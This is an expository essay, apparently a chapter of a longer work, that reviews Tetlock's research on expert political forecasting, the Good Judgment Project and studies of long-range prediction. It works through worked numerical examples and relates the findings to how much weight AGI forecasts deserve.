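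### What the experts had to do

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock promised them anonymity.

Most questions offered three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth being below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. Experts divided ten points among the outcomes, so 6, 2 and 2 meant probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 percent. Most forecasts were for one, three or five years ahead, and the experts answered questions both inside and outside their own fields.

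Sources disagree about how many forecasts Tetlock collected. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) give about 28,000 in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, while Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) give 82,361 in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. The larger figure probably counts each forecast's three probabilities separately, since a third of 82,361 is about 27,450, which is close to the smaller figure.

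Tetlock compared the experts with a dart-throwing chimpanzee, meaning a forecaster who gives every outcome the same chance. An expert can know more than the chimpanzee and still forecast less accurately if she is overconfident. Suppose each question has three possible outcomes, and the one she favours happens half the time. If she gives it 80 percent and the other two 10 percent each, her average squared error is 0.253, which is worse than the chimpanzee's 0.222. If she has the same knowledge but gives it 50 percent and the others 25 percent each, her error is 0.208, which is better than the chimpanzee's.

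### Who forecast well

Tetlock looked for traits that separated good forecasters from bad ones. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and left-right politics made no significant difference, and famous experts did slightly worse. How people reasoned mattered most. Tetlock measured this with a questionnaire that included questions about whether they could usually see how both sides in a conflict might be right, and whether they made important decisions quickly and confidently. It also described the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between foxes and hedgehogs and asked which they resembled. People's answers tended to correlate, so Tetlock could combine them into a single scale from fox to hedgehog. Many people were somewhere in the middle.

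Foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists the results on a scale that combines the two, where higher is better and zero is the average expert's score.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted to past data | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's recent path | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of the same path | 0.025 |
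| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Base rate for the whole period, including the years being forecast | 0 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Recent base rate, narrow reference class | −0.025 |
| Recent base rate, wide reference class | −0.045 |

The most accurate forecasts came from statistical models that predict a figure from its own recent values and those of related figures, such as next year's growth from the last two years' growth and interest rates. On average, these models explained 47 percent of the variation in outcomes. The best foxes explained about 20 percent and the worst hedgehogs less than 7 percent, but the typical gap between the two groups was smaller than the gap between these extremes.

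The link between style and accuracy was significant at the 1 percent level, which means that chance alone would produce a link this strong about once in a hundred tries. But Tetlock tested many traits, and if he had tested 20 unrelated ones, there would be an 18 percent chance that at least one would reach that level by luck. Foxes kept their lead on both short-term and long-term questions, and both inside and outside their own fields, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

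The table's results are also a problem for replacing theories with base rates. Forecasts that assumed each outcome would happen as often as it had in the recent past were no better than the hedgehogs' forecasts, and they were worse with a wide reference class than with a narrow one. Extrapolating from each case's own past did better. AI forecasters can do this with METR's time horizons, but they have no past cases of AGI from which to judge which horizon is long enough.

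### The chimpanzee and the easy questions

Many people remember the study for the claim that experts forecast no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee. Tetlock helped spread it by writing in *Superforecasting* (2015), with the journalist Dan Gardner, that the average expert was roughly as accurate as the chimpanzee (quoted by Life Itself). In 2016 the British politician Michael Gove cited the study when he said, about leaving the European Union, that Britain had had enough of experts. Tetlock called this use of his book a "somewhat dangerous misreading" in an interview with 80,000 Hours (*Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*).

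Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later wrote in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that Tetlock's book didn't show experts to be no better than dart-tossing chimpanzees. Experts did struggle to beat people from other fields, and to beat simple extrapolation on questions about leaders, policies and the economy. Their accuracy also fell as the questions looked further ahead. But the book had no data on whether forecasting more than five years ahead is futile, which Tetlock and his colleagues later examined using forecasts covering up to 25 years.

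The experts' clearest failing was overconfidence. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90 percent sure of something, it happened about 70 percent of the time. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, about 15 percent of the events they gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27 percent of the events they considered sure things didn't happen. But Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates, who did much worse than the experts and worse than random guessing. So the study doesn't support ignoring experts in favor of the general public.

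The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the experts deserved a better verdict. On Econlib (2005), he pointed out that Tetlock had deliberately left out questions that experts would find "dumb", which are the ones a field agrees on, and so had tested experts only where they were likely to be wrong. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, on his blog Bet On It, Caplan added that the questions were too easy for the chimpanzee, because Tetlock had already divided the possible answers into sensible ranges. The chimpanzee could never predict, for example, that an economy would grow by a million percent.

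The choice of questions could change the comparison a lot. Suppose experts only match the chimpanzee's error of 0.222 on hard questions but have an error of 0.01 on questions where their field agrees. In a test with equal numbers of both, their average error would be 0.116, about half the chimpanzee's. Robin Hanson called Caplan's idea a fine hypothesis and hoped someone would test it.

Even if Caplan is right, his objection doesn't explain why foxes beat hedgehogs, since both answered the same kind of question. It also gives AGI forecasters little reassurance, because Tetlock kept questions that specialists disagree about in his study, and they disagree about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

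### Specialists with one big theory

Many people who write about AGI are specialists who use one theory to forecast events several years away. Tetlock's hedgehogs did especially badly under these conditions. Foxes forecast better in their own field than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast worse in theirs. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* describes the long-term forecasts of hedgehog experts as notably weak. Tetlock said in his 2007 talk that hedgehogs did worse, especially over the long term, than people who merely followed the news.

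LeCompte suggests two reasons. A rigid view of the world becomes less accurate the further ahead someone projects it, and hedgehogs may become less flexible as they learn more. For example, a libertarian who knows Poland well can think of many more reasons why it will develop as libertarians expect than one who has only read about it in newspapers. Gardner and Tetlock noticed that when experts explained themselves, hedgehogs tended to say "moreover", adding one argument for their conclusion to another, while foxes tended to say "however".

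Hedgehogs with extreme political views did far worse than moderate ones, while extremism made little difference to foxes. The hedgehogs' most common mistake was to predict too much change. This should worry people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years, because they are predicting a great deal of change. But if AI really is speeding up its own development, the people who predict little change will be wrong. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term.

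The study's longest common time span was five years, and several forecasters now expect AGI or something close to it within that time. The AI Futures Project, for example, gives a date of 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The short time span is therefore less of a problem for applying the study to AGI than it once seemed. The difference in subject is a bigger problem, because Tetlock asked about elections, wars and economic growth, where forecasters can look back on many earlier cases.

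Hedgehogs have some successes that foxes lack. In his 2007 talk, Tetlock credited them with predicting the civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. They also predicted a global depression, a nuclear attack by a developing country and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, none of which had happened by then. He tried giving extra credit for bold predictions that came true, but no reasonable amount raised the hedgehogs' scores to the foxes' level.

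Hedgehogs may still be worth listening to because a missed disaster does much more harm than a false alarm. If one alarm in 20 is right, acting on all of them is worthwhile as long as the burden of each precaution is less than a twentieth of the harm it would prevent. This calculation uses the alarms' actual success rate of 5 percent. A hedgehog who says she is 90 percent sure greatly overestimates the danger, even if her warning is useful.

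Collins also reports that when Tetlock averaged the hedgehogs' forecasts, the average beat 95 percent of the individual hedgehogs. It was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, which beat about 70 percent of individual foxes. If a libertarian gives an event a 90 percent chance and a socialist gives it 10 percent, both may be badly wrong, but their forecasts average to a moderate 50 percent. So the hedgehogs' theories seem to contain useful information that the hedgehogs' overconfidence hides. This supports letting such theories inform an estimate, provided they come from opposing camps, because averaging the forecasts of ten people who all believe in an intelligence explosion would not remove any error they share.

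Tschoegl and Armstrong add that hedgehogs can show how widely outcomes could vary. Adrian Tschoegl had forecast the Japanese economy for fund managers, who consulted several forecasters to see how far they disagreed. His rule of thumb for their approach was to consult four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, and average the six forecasts. If the foxes say 20, 25, 25 and 30 percent and the hedgehogs say 5 and 75, the average rises only from 25 to 30 percent, but the range grows from 10 points to 70. On this view, a hedgehog who moves towards the consensus becomes less useful, because the fund manager already consults enough foxes.

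### Changing one's mind

Tetlock also tested how experts reacted when their predictions turned out wrong. He asked them beforehand how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was. He then used Bayes' rule to calculate how much they should change their confidence in their own view once the outcome was known.

Suppose an expert is 80 percent sure of her view. She gives an event a 20 percent chance if she is right and an 80 percent chance if her rival is. If the event happens, she should be only 50 percent sure, a fall of 30 points. Collins reports that after such surprises, foxes changed their confidence by about 59 percent of the amount they should have, and hedgehogs by 19 percent. In this example, a typical fox would end up 62 percent sure of her view, and a typical hedgehog 74 percent.

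LeCompte reports that when their forecasts came true, foxes changed their beliefs by 60 percent of the amount they should have, and hedgehogs by 80 percent. So foxes were slow to learn from both successes and failures, while hedgehogs learned about four times as readily from success as from failure. If a success should raise an expert's confidence by 10 points and a failure should lower it by 10, a fox who has one of each gains six points and loses six. A hedgehog gains eight and loses two, and ends up more confident when her confidence should not have changed.

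Hedgehogs were also more likely to make excuses for failed forecasts. Some said that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, that they had been almost right or right too early, or that they had made the right mistake because it was better to be safe than sorry. Any of these excuses may be true, and Yudkowsky may be right that deep learning didn't refute his 2008 argument. But Tetlock noticed that experts almost never accepted the same excuses from their rivals. Giving partial credit for near misses improved the hedgehogs' scores, but they caught up with the foxes only if the credit was implausibly large.

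Some hedgehogs argued that the questions were too short-term and that their theories would eventually prove correct. A few may have been right, but the hedgehogs' ideologies differed so much that most must have been wrong about the long-term course of history.

### When foxes considered too much

If closed minds cause bad forecasts, considering more possibilities should help. Tetlock tested this by having some of his experts work through detailed scenarios. In one exercise, around the time of Quebec's referendum on leaving Canada, experts considered whether the country would break up. They gave a probability to each of many combinations of election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility, instead of estimating the chance of a breakup directly.

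The probabilities of all the ways that events could unfold should add up to 100 percent. The experts' estimates did when they answered the simple question, but after the scenario exercise they added up to 158 percent on average, and the foxes' to 209 percent. Each scenario seemed plausible once somebody described it, and the foxes were more willing to take each one seriously than the hedgehogs, who mostly dismissed any scenario that didn't fit their theory.

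Tetlock then asked the experts to adjust their figures so that they added up to 100 percent, but this didn't restore the foxes' original forecasts. Suppose a fox first gave Canada a 20 percent chance of breaking up. After the exercise, her probabilities add up to 80 percent for the scenarios in which Canada breaks up and 129 percent for those in which it stays together. If she scales everything down in proportion, the chance of a break-up becomes 38 percent. (The split is invented, but the total of 209 percent is the foxes' average.) Collins reports that the exercise reduced the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level. LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited, so the size of the loss is less certain than the finding that the probabilities added up to more than 100 percent.

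One drawback of studying many frameworks is that a forecaster who reads *AI 2027*, Hanson's account of brain emulations and Drexler's account of AI services in detail will find each of them more plausible afterwards. In Tetlock's exercises, this effect was larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and larger for experts than for people outside their field. The forecaster can partly protect herself by writing down her estimate before she starts reading, and by checking that her probabilities for incompatible futures add up to no more than 100 percent.

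### What the scale measures

Tetlock's scale measures how people think, not whether their theories are true. His hedgehogs included socialists, believers in free markets, environmental pessimists and technological optimists. A forecaster who gives Bostrom's theory a quarter of the weight in an estimate is treating it as a fox would, while one who sees AI as a normal technology and derives every forecast from the history of electricity is a hedgehog. So disagreeing with Yudkowsky doesn't make someone a fox, and it isn't fair to dismiss his theory because he resembles a hedgehog.

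The results also don't show that a hedgehog would improve by acting like a fox. Tetlock observed that foxes were more accurate, but they may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful with numbers. The scenario exercise, his closest attempt to make people more open-minded, made foxes less accurate and left hedgehogs' accuracy unchanged. Some of the link between thinking style and accuracy may come from how he built the scale. If confident people score as hedgehogs, the hedgehog group will tend to include people who make overconfident forecasts. However, this wouldn't explain why foxes also did better at discrimination.

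Collins also suspects that the experts put in little effort, answering many questions off the top of their heads with nothing at stake, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith each wrote a long report to support a few numbers. But low effort can't be the whole explanation, because the experts should have had good theories ready to use in their own fields, and the hedgehogs did worse there.

Tetlock recognised that hedgehogs have virtues outside forecasting. In the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he remarks that scientists value the tenacity needed to find something simple beneath a complicated surface, which is close to the opposite of what made his experts accurate. He said in his 2007 talk that the smartest foxes take pieces of ideas from many hedgehogs, so foxes would have less to draw on without hedgehogs.

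### In defence of hedgehogs

In July 2011 the online magazine Cato Unbound published a debate about these results. Gardner and Tetlock opened it by noting that *The Economist*'s preview of 2011 had missed the Arab uprisings, the Japanese tsunami and the killing of Osama bin Laden. They argued that in political and economic forecasting, expertise adds very little to what an attentive reader of good newspapers already knows. They recommended testing forecasters against each other and preparing for surprises, as New Zealand had done by constructing buildings to withstand earthquakes.

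The economist John Cochrane replied with *In Defense of the Hedgehogs*. He agreed that nobody can forecast the economy well, and that large models built on economic theory do no better than simple correlations. But he thought Tetlock had asked the wrong questions. Economists mostly make conditional forecasts, such as how much more people will produce if the government spends a trillion dollars, and correlations don't help with these. For example, a certain pattern in interest rates often comes before a recession, but a government can't prevent the recession by changing the pattern, just as it can't make the weekend sunny by forcing the weather forecaster to predict sun.

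Cochrane argued that sticking to a few principles works better for conditional forecasts, because people who mix many perspectives get muddled. His best example was Milton Friedman, who said in a speech published in 1968 that continued inflation wouldn't keep unemployment down and would lead to both high inflation and stagnation. Friedman didn't claim to know the next quarter's inflation. Most economists around him disagreed with his forecast, but events in the 1970s proved him right.

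Much of the theory about AI risk is also conditional. Bostrom's argument, for instance, leaves open whether anyone will build a highly capable agent with the wrong goal. If Cochrane is right, a forecaster could use such a theory for the conditional step and estimate the rest in other ways, so the theory would be only one input to her estimate.

In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock replied that Cochrane's idea was worth testing, but they doubted it for two reasons. First, they knew of no evidence that experts are any better at predicting which policies governments will adopt than at predicting wars or growth. Second, people tend to overestimate the probability of detailed combinations of events, as Tversky and Kahneman had shown. Gardner and Tetlock's example was a dam that collapses and drowns many Californians.

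Neither reason quite answers Cochrane's claim. An economist may know roughly what a tax would raise without having any idea whether the government will introduce it. The chance of a flood if a dam collapses is different from the chance that both happen. Gardner and Tetlock made a stronger point when they said that finding examples of successful hedgehogs is much easier than keeping score of their forecasts. Cochrane picked Friedman as an example after the outcome was known, and anyone could list economists who were equally confident in one principle and wrong.

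The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita made a different defence in *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011). He argued that experts know many facts but have no reliable method for drawing conclusions from them, and that game theory provides one. Game theory is the mathematics of how people choose when the result depends on what others choose. He starts like a fox, by asking many specialists who wants to influence a decision, what outcome each person favours, how much they care, how flexible they are and how much power they have. He doesn't ask the specialists to predict the result. He then puts their answers into a single model, as a hedgehog would, and uses it to predict the result and how each person will behave along the way.

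Bueno de Mesquita said that the CIA and others credited such methods with about 90 percent accuracy. He also described a prediction from May 2010 that Hosni Mubarak's regime in Egypt faced replacement within a year, especially by the Muslim Brotherhood. Mubarak fell within that year, in February 2011, but the army took over first and the Brotherhood's candidate won the presidency only in 2012. Bueno de Mesquita's earlier article *Judging Judgment* argues that certain models have beaten both experts and rival models in direct comparisons.

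Gardner and Tetlock wanted to compare the model with a stricter benchmark, the simple average of forecasts by the specialists who supply its data. Even if the model beats 80 percent of those specialists, their average might too, so the model would have to beat the average to show that the game theory adds something. Gardner and Tetlock also thought a mixture of fox and hedgehog might well be the best method, and Bueno de Mesquita said he was eager to take part in a test.

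### Hanson's fair test

In *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs*, Hanson proposed a way to test Cochrane's claim. Organisers would collect conditional forecasts from both foxes and hedgehogs and score only the forecasts whose conditions came true. The main drawback is the number of forecasts needed. If one condition in five comes true, organisers need 1,000 forecasts to get 200 they can score.

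People would also have to agree on whether a condition has come true. Gardner and Tetlock warned that governments rarely adopt exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind, which gives her an excuse if she is wrong. People would find it easier to agree on a condition that names a particular bill and a date than on one such as "if a country passes a law to regulate AI".

Hanson's test also can't check everything that Cochrane wanted economists to predict. Suppose a forecaster says that a stimulus will add 2 percent to national income, and that income will then grow by 3 percent. If the government passes the stimulus and income grows by 3 percent, she gets a good score. But nobody can observe how much income would have grown without the stimulus, so she may still have been wrong about its effect. The same problem would apply to a forecast of how much a safety law would reduce the risk from AI.

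Hanson doubted that prominent hedgehogs would take part, because people pay for access to impressive academics and rarely ask how accurate they are. Bueno de Mesquita objected that he had published many predictions in advance. He had also entered a contest organised by an American defence agency in 2003, which compared about six quantitative methods on questions about al-Qaeda, and said that his had won. Hanson praised him for this but replied that the other methods were probably hedgehogs as well, in which case the contest couldn't show whether hedgehogs are better than foxes.

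### Accurate theorists and true theories

In *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (*Critical Review*, 2024), Tetlock returned to what a forecasting record can show about a theory. Critics often complain that theories of international relations make no predictions that could prove them wrong. Tetlock considers this unfair, because such theories describe what happens when everything else stays equal, which it never does in world politics. But theorists also advise governments, and he thinks people can reasonably ask how accurate they have been. A good record gives some reason to believe a theorist's claims about a policy's likely results, but it is weak evidence that her theory is true.

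Someone with a true theory can still forecast badly, and someone with a false one can forecast well, because forecasting also requires judgments about the particular case. For example, a realist in international relations holds that states mainly pursue power and security. To forecast whether two countries will go to war within three years, she also has to judge their leaders, armies and economies. She can get these wrong even if realism is true, while somebody with a false theory may judge them well.

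Suppose that people who hold the true theory get 60 percent of such questions right, and people who hold a false one get 50 percent. If a theorist is right on seven questions out of ten, the odds that her theory is true rise by a factor of

(0.6 ÷ 0.5)⁷ × (0.4 ÷ 0.5)³ ≈ 1.8.

Someone who gave the theory a 50 percent chance of being true should now give it about 65 percent. The evidence is useful but far from proof. Most theories of AI don't yet have ten clear predictions to score.

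The distinction also limits what a theorist can claim if her theory turns out to be true. Even if instrumental convergence is correct, a person who believes in it may have no skill at estimating how soon developers will build dangerous systems or how well governments will respond. Other people need to know how accurate she has been on questions that require the same kinds of judgement before they can decide how much weight to give her probability of catastrophe.

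## Forecasting tournaments and the record of long-range prediction

Tetlock's study of experts showed who forecast well, but not what would make people forecast better. He got a chance to study that in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency that serves American intelligence, invited five university-based groups to compete at predicting world events. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, ran until 2015 and had the most accurate forecasts in each of the first two years. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. A typical question stayed open for about three months, and forecasters could revise their answers as often as they liked.

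### Training, teams and superforecasters

The project recruited more than 2,000 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. During the tournament, it randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone, work alone but see other people's forecasts, or join a team. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for the first two years and 199 questions.

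Probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for a reference class, average the estimates of existing models, polls and expert panels, and watch for overconfidence. Scenario training taught people to imagine more scenarios, but warned them against predicting too much change and against giving incompatible outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent, as Tetlock's experts had done in his scenario exercise. Both improved accuracy, though probability training helped more. Considering many scenarios may therefore be safe for people who know about these mistakes.

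In the second year the researchers kept only the probability training. They used the doubled version of the Brier score, so the table below halves their figures. (Halving is exact only for yes-or-no questions, which were about three-quarters of the total.)

| Forecasters in the second year | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
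| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| In a team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle of the period when a question was open, training cut the error of people working alone by about 8 percent, and working in an untrained team cut it by about 18 percent. These raw averages are only a rough guide because participants chose which questions to answer, but training and teamwork still helped after the researchers adjusted for question difficulty.

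The superforecasters were the best 60 people from the first year, roughly the top 2 percent. The researchers put them in five elite teams, a practice they called tracking. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if luck had explained their success. In the middle weeks their error was about a third lower than that of trained people in ordinary teams.

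Tracking wasn't a randomised experiment, however. The superforecasters were already better forecasters than other people, so nobody can tell how much the elite teams added. To measure that, the researchers could have picked their 120 best forecasters and put a random half in ordinary teams. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Frequent revision can't fully explain their lead, because they were already well ahead in the first week.

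Forecasters who used good methods were still sometimes surprised. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether government forces would be in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question and untrained people working alone scored 0.66, where lower is better. An event with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five, so this result isn't evidence against using base rates.

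A later report from the project, which Luke Muehlhauser describes in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, covers slightly longer periods. Around 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were about as likely to lean the wrong way as the right way. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance that early, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but says nobody can know from these data.

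### What accurate forecasters had in common

For *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 people who had taken part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. The table shows how strongly various traits and circumstances correlated with accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Trait or circumstance | Correlation with accuracy |
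|---|---|
| Revising forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Spending longer on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Describing oneself as a fox | 0.09 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in accuracy that a trait accounts for. Frequent revision accounts for about 24 percent, and open-minded thinking (weighing evidence fairly even when it contradicts one's own beliefs) for about 1 percent. Revision helps partly because people who return to a question have read more news since their first forecast. When the researchers counted only each person's first forecast, the benefit of frequent revision disappeared.

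The last row is the closest thing in the study to a test of using theories. The researchers described hedgehogs and foxes in two sentences and asked people which they resembled when making predictions. Self-described foxes were very slightly more accurate. Mellers and colleagues say this result is not significant, though it is nearly the same size as the result for open-minded thinking, which they call significant. The paper also contains a reporting mistake, because it gives 1.9 and 6 as the lowest and highest answers to a single question whose options ran from 1 to 5.

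The tournament wasn't a good test of whether broad theories help. Nobody randomly assigned forecasters to use or avoid one. The training encouraged people to use reference classes and existing statistical models, but it also included other advice, and the experiment measured only the combined effect. Broad theories also have little chance to prove useful on questions that last three months. For example, a theory of how democracies decline is very little help in predicting whether one prime minister will resign by New Year.

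### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

The most famous claim about the project is that superforecasters were about 30 percent more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. The research group Arb reviewed the evidence in 2022 and concluded that it was much weaker than people assumed. The main comparison was between the project's best method of combining forecasts and a prediction market in which analysts traded on the outcomes of events. The analysts seem to have traded little. When the project's own forecasters used a market, they did about as well as the analysts.

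The method of combining forecasts can make a large difference to their accuracy. According to Mellers and colleagues, the project's best formula gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts, and moved the average closer to 0 or 100 percent. The last step makes sense when people have independent evidence, like the three analysts in the example of the wanted man. Suppose the average forecast is 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. Squaring the odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84 percent. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.024, even though no forecaster has changed their estimate.

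A 30 percent gap could therefore come from the formula rather than the forecasters. It would still be impressive if volunteers using public information matched professionals with classified information. But such a result wouldn't show that generalists forecast better than specialists, let alone that they would do so on AI.

### Forecasts over 25 years

In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious claims and lucky guesses. He later found some evidence in forecasts he had collected in 1988 and 1997 from small groups of experts and well-educated generalists. The forecasts ran up to 25 years, and by 2022 he could score them.

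In some questions, forecasters predicted whether particular countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare that they had one. In others, from 1997 only, they predicted whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that always gave the true base rate for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

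| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| "No change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| True base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "No change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| True base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

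These scores look excellent next to those from the Good Judgment Project, but only because the events were rare. Forecasting 0 percent every time gives a score equal to the base rate, so the score of 0.05 after 25 years is impressive because it is lower than the 0.12 from the "no change" rule.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did clearly better than the others. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to countries that went on to test and declare a weapon, and 9 percent to countries that didn't. The others gave 52 and 13 percent. When specialists gave a country more than a 50 percent chance, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others.

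Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Both specialists and others found borders harder to forecast and tended to predict too little change. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the results differed because engineers know exactly what a country needs to build a bomb, while political scientists have no equally firm account of why borders change.

The researchers also think that answering a few questions might reproduce most of the nuclear specialists' judgement: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is in danger, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, military strikes or economic help could persuade it to stop. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring their weapons and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan held tests the next year, and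 North Korea did in 2006. The questions amount to a theory of sorts, but a narrow one that requires detailed knowledge of each country. It is closer to a theory of why one chip design beats another than to Kurzweil's account of all technology.

The specialists were also better at working out how risk builds up over time. If a risk stays constant, the chance over several periods is

1 − (1 − chance in one period)^(number of periods).

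If the risk stays constant, a 10 percent risk over five years compounds to 19 percent over ten and 41 percent over 25. Most people whose five-year estimate was 10 percent or more raised their estimates for the longer periods by too little, and the proliferation specialists came closest to the compounded figures. AI forecasters face the same problem whenever they turn a yearly risk into a risk by 2070. A 1 percent yearly risk comes to 63 percent over a century.

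Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group and 11 of the second counted as nuclear specialists, largely by their own description. Participants spent about a minute on each country. The scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, so people who thought a risk was 3 percent had to answer zero, and 65 percent of answers were zero. The researchers had also picked subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

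Another weakness is that only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed status, although the statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and period as separate cases. The averages and spreads in the paper imply that these three countries account for about half of the specialists' lead at 25 years. The rest came from giving lower probabilities to countries that never tested a weapon. The specialists also led when the researchers counted only the harder cases, such as these three countries and Iran. So the specialists probably had real skill, but it would be unwise to rely on its exact size.

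### Did a broad view of the world change the forecasts?

In 1997 the researchers also asked for opinions on whether nuclear deterrence is robust or so fragile that chance or human irrationality could easily break it, and on whether world politics was going through a transformation that would make the old contest for power irrelevant. Both questions are about broad theories, so this part of the study resembles the use of frameworks in AI forecasting.

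Forecasters who thought deterrence was fragile gave nuclear war a higher probability. The correlation rose from 0.55 for the next ten years to 0.77 for the next hundred, so the theory mattered most where forecasters had the least evidence. Those who expected a transformation also gave nuclear war a higher probability, with correlations of about 0.4. This surprised the researchers and suggests that an observer can't always guess what someone's theory will lead them to predict.

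But opinions about deterrence had no relationship with forecasts about which countries would get the bomb, probably because people could judge those countries one at a time by looking at their reactors, enemies and allies. Nobody could do the same for nuclear war, which had not happened since 1945. This explanation is tentative because there were only 34 forecasters. It does fit AI forecasting, where people who agree about next year's test scores can disagree enormously about the risk of catastrophe.

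The forecasters who thought deterrence was robust also had better scores on nuclear war. The correlation was 0.51, larger than any in the table of traits from the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock and colleagues report no such link for the view that politics was changing fundamentally. The correlation does not prove that the deterrence theory was right, because it is a single result. No nuclear war happened by 2022, so everyone who gave it a lower probability got a better score.

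Suppose that people who believe in fragile deterrence give nuclear war a 30 percent chance within 25 years, and people who believe in robust deterrence give it 5 percent. Avoiding nuclear war for those 25 years is then 70 percent likely on the first view and 95 percent likely on the second. If the period passes without nuclear war, someone who started out evenly split between the two views should be only about 58 percent sure that deterrence is robust.

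The researchers also calculated how the scores would have changed if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The proliferation specialists had given this an average probability of 5 percent, compared with 13 percent for the others. Their error would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, so the most accurate group would have become the least accurate. The same could happen to anyone who has earned a good record on AI by predicting that no disaster will occur.

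### Judging the futurists

One could learn faster by scoring predictions that people made decades ago. Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more, but could learn very little from it.

Many of the old predictions are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters said a central store of data "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Other predictions are precise, such as a 1972 prediction that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. But even precise predictions rarely came with probabilities, so we usually can't check the forecasters' calibration.

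Scoring can also go wrong. Muehlhauser commissioned a study of more than 400 long-range forecasts. The study treated each one as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that America's deep-space stations would have in 1985, and the study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972. Another forecast put the share of working-age Canadian women with jobs in 1990 at 55.2 percent. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5 percent, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the rate had already reached 55 percent in 1985. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

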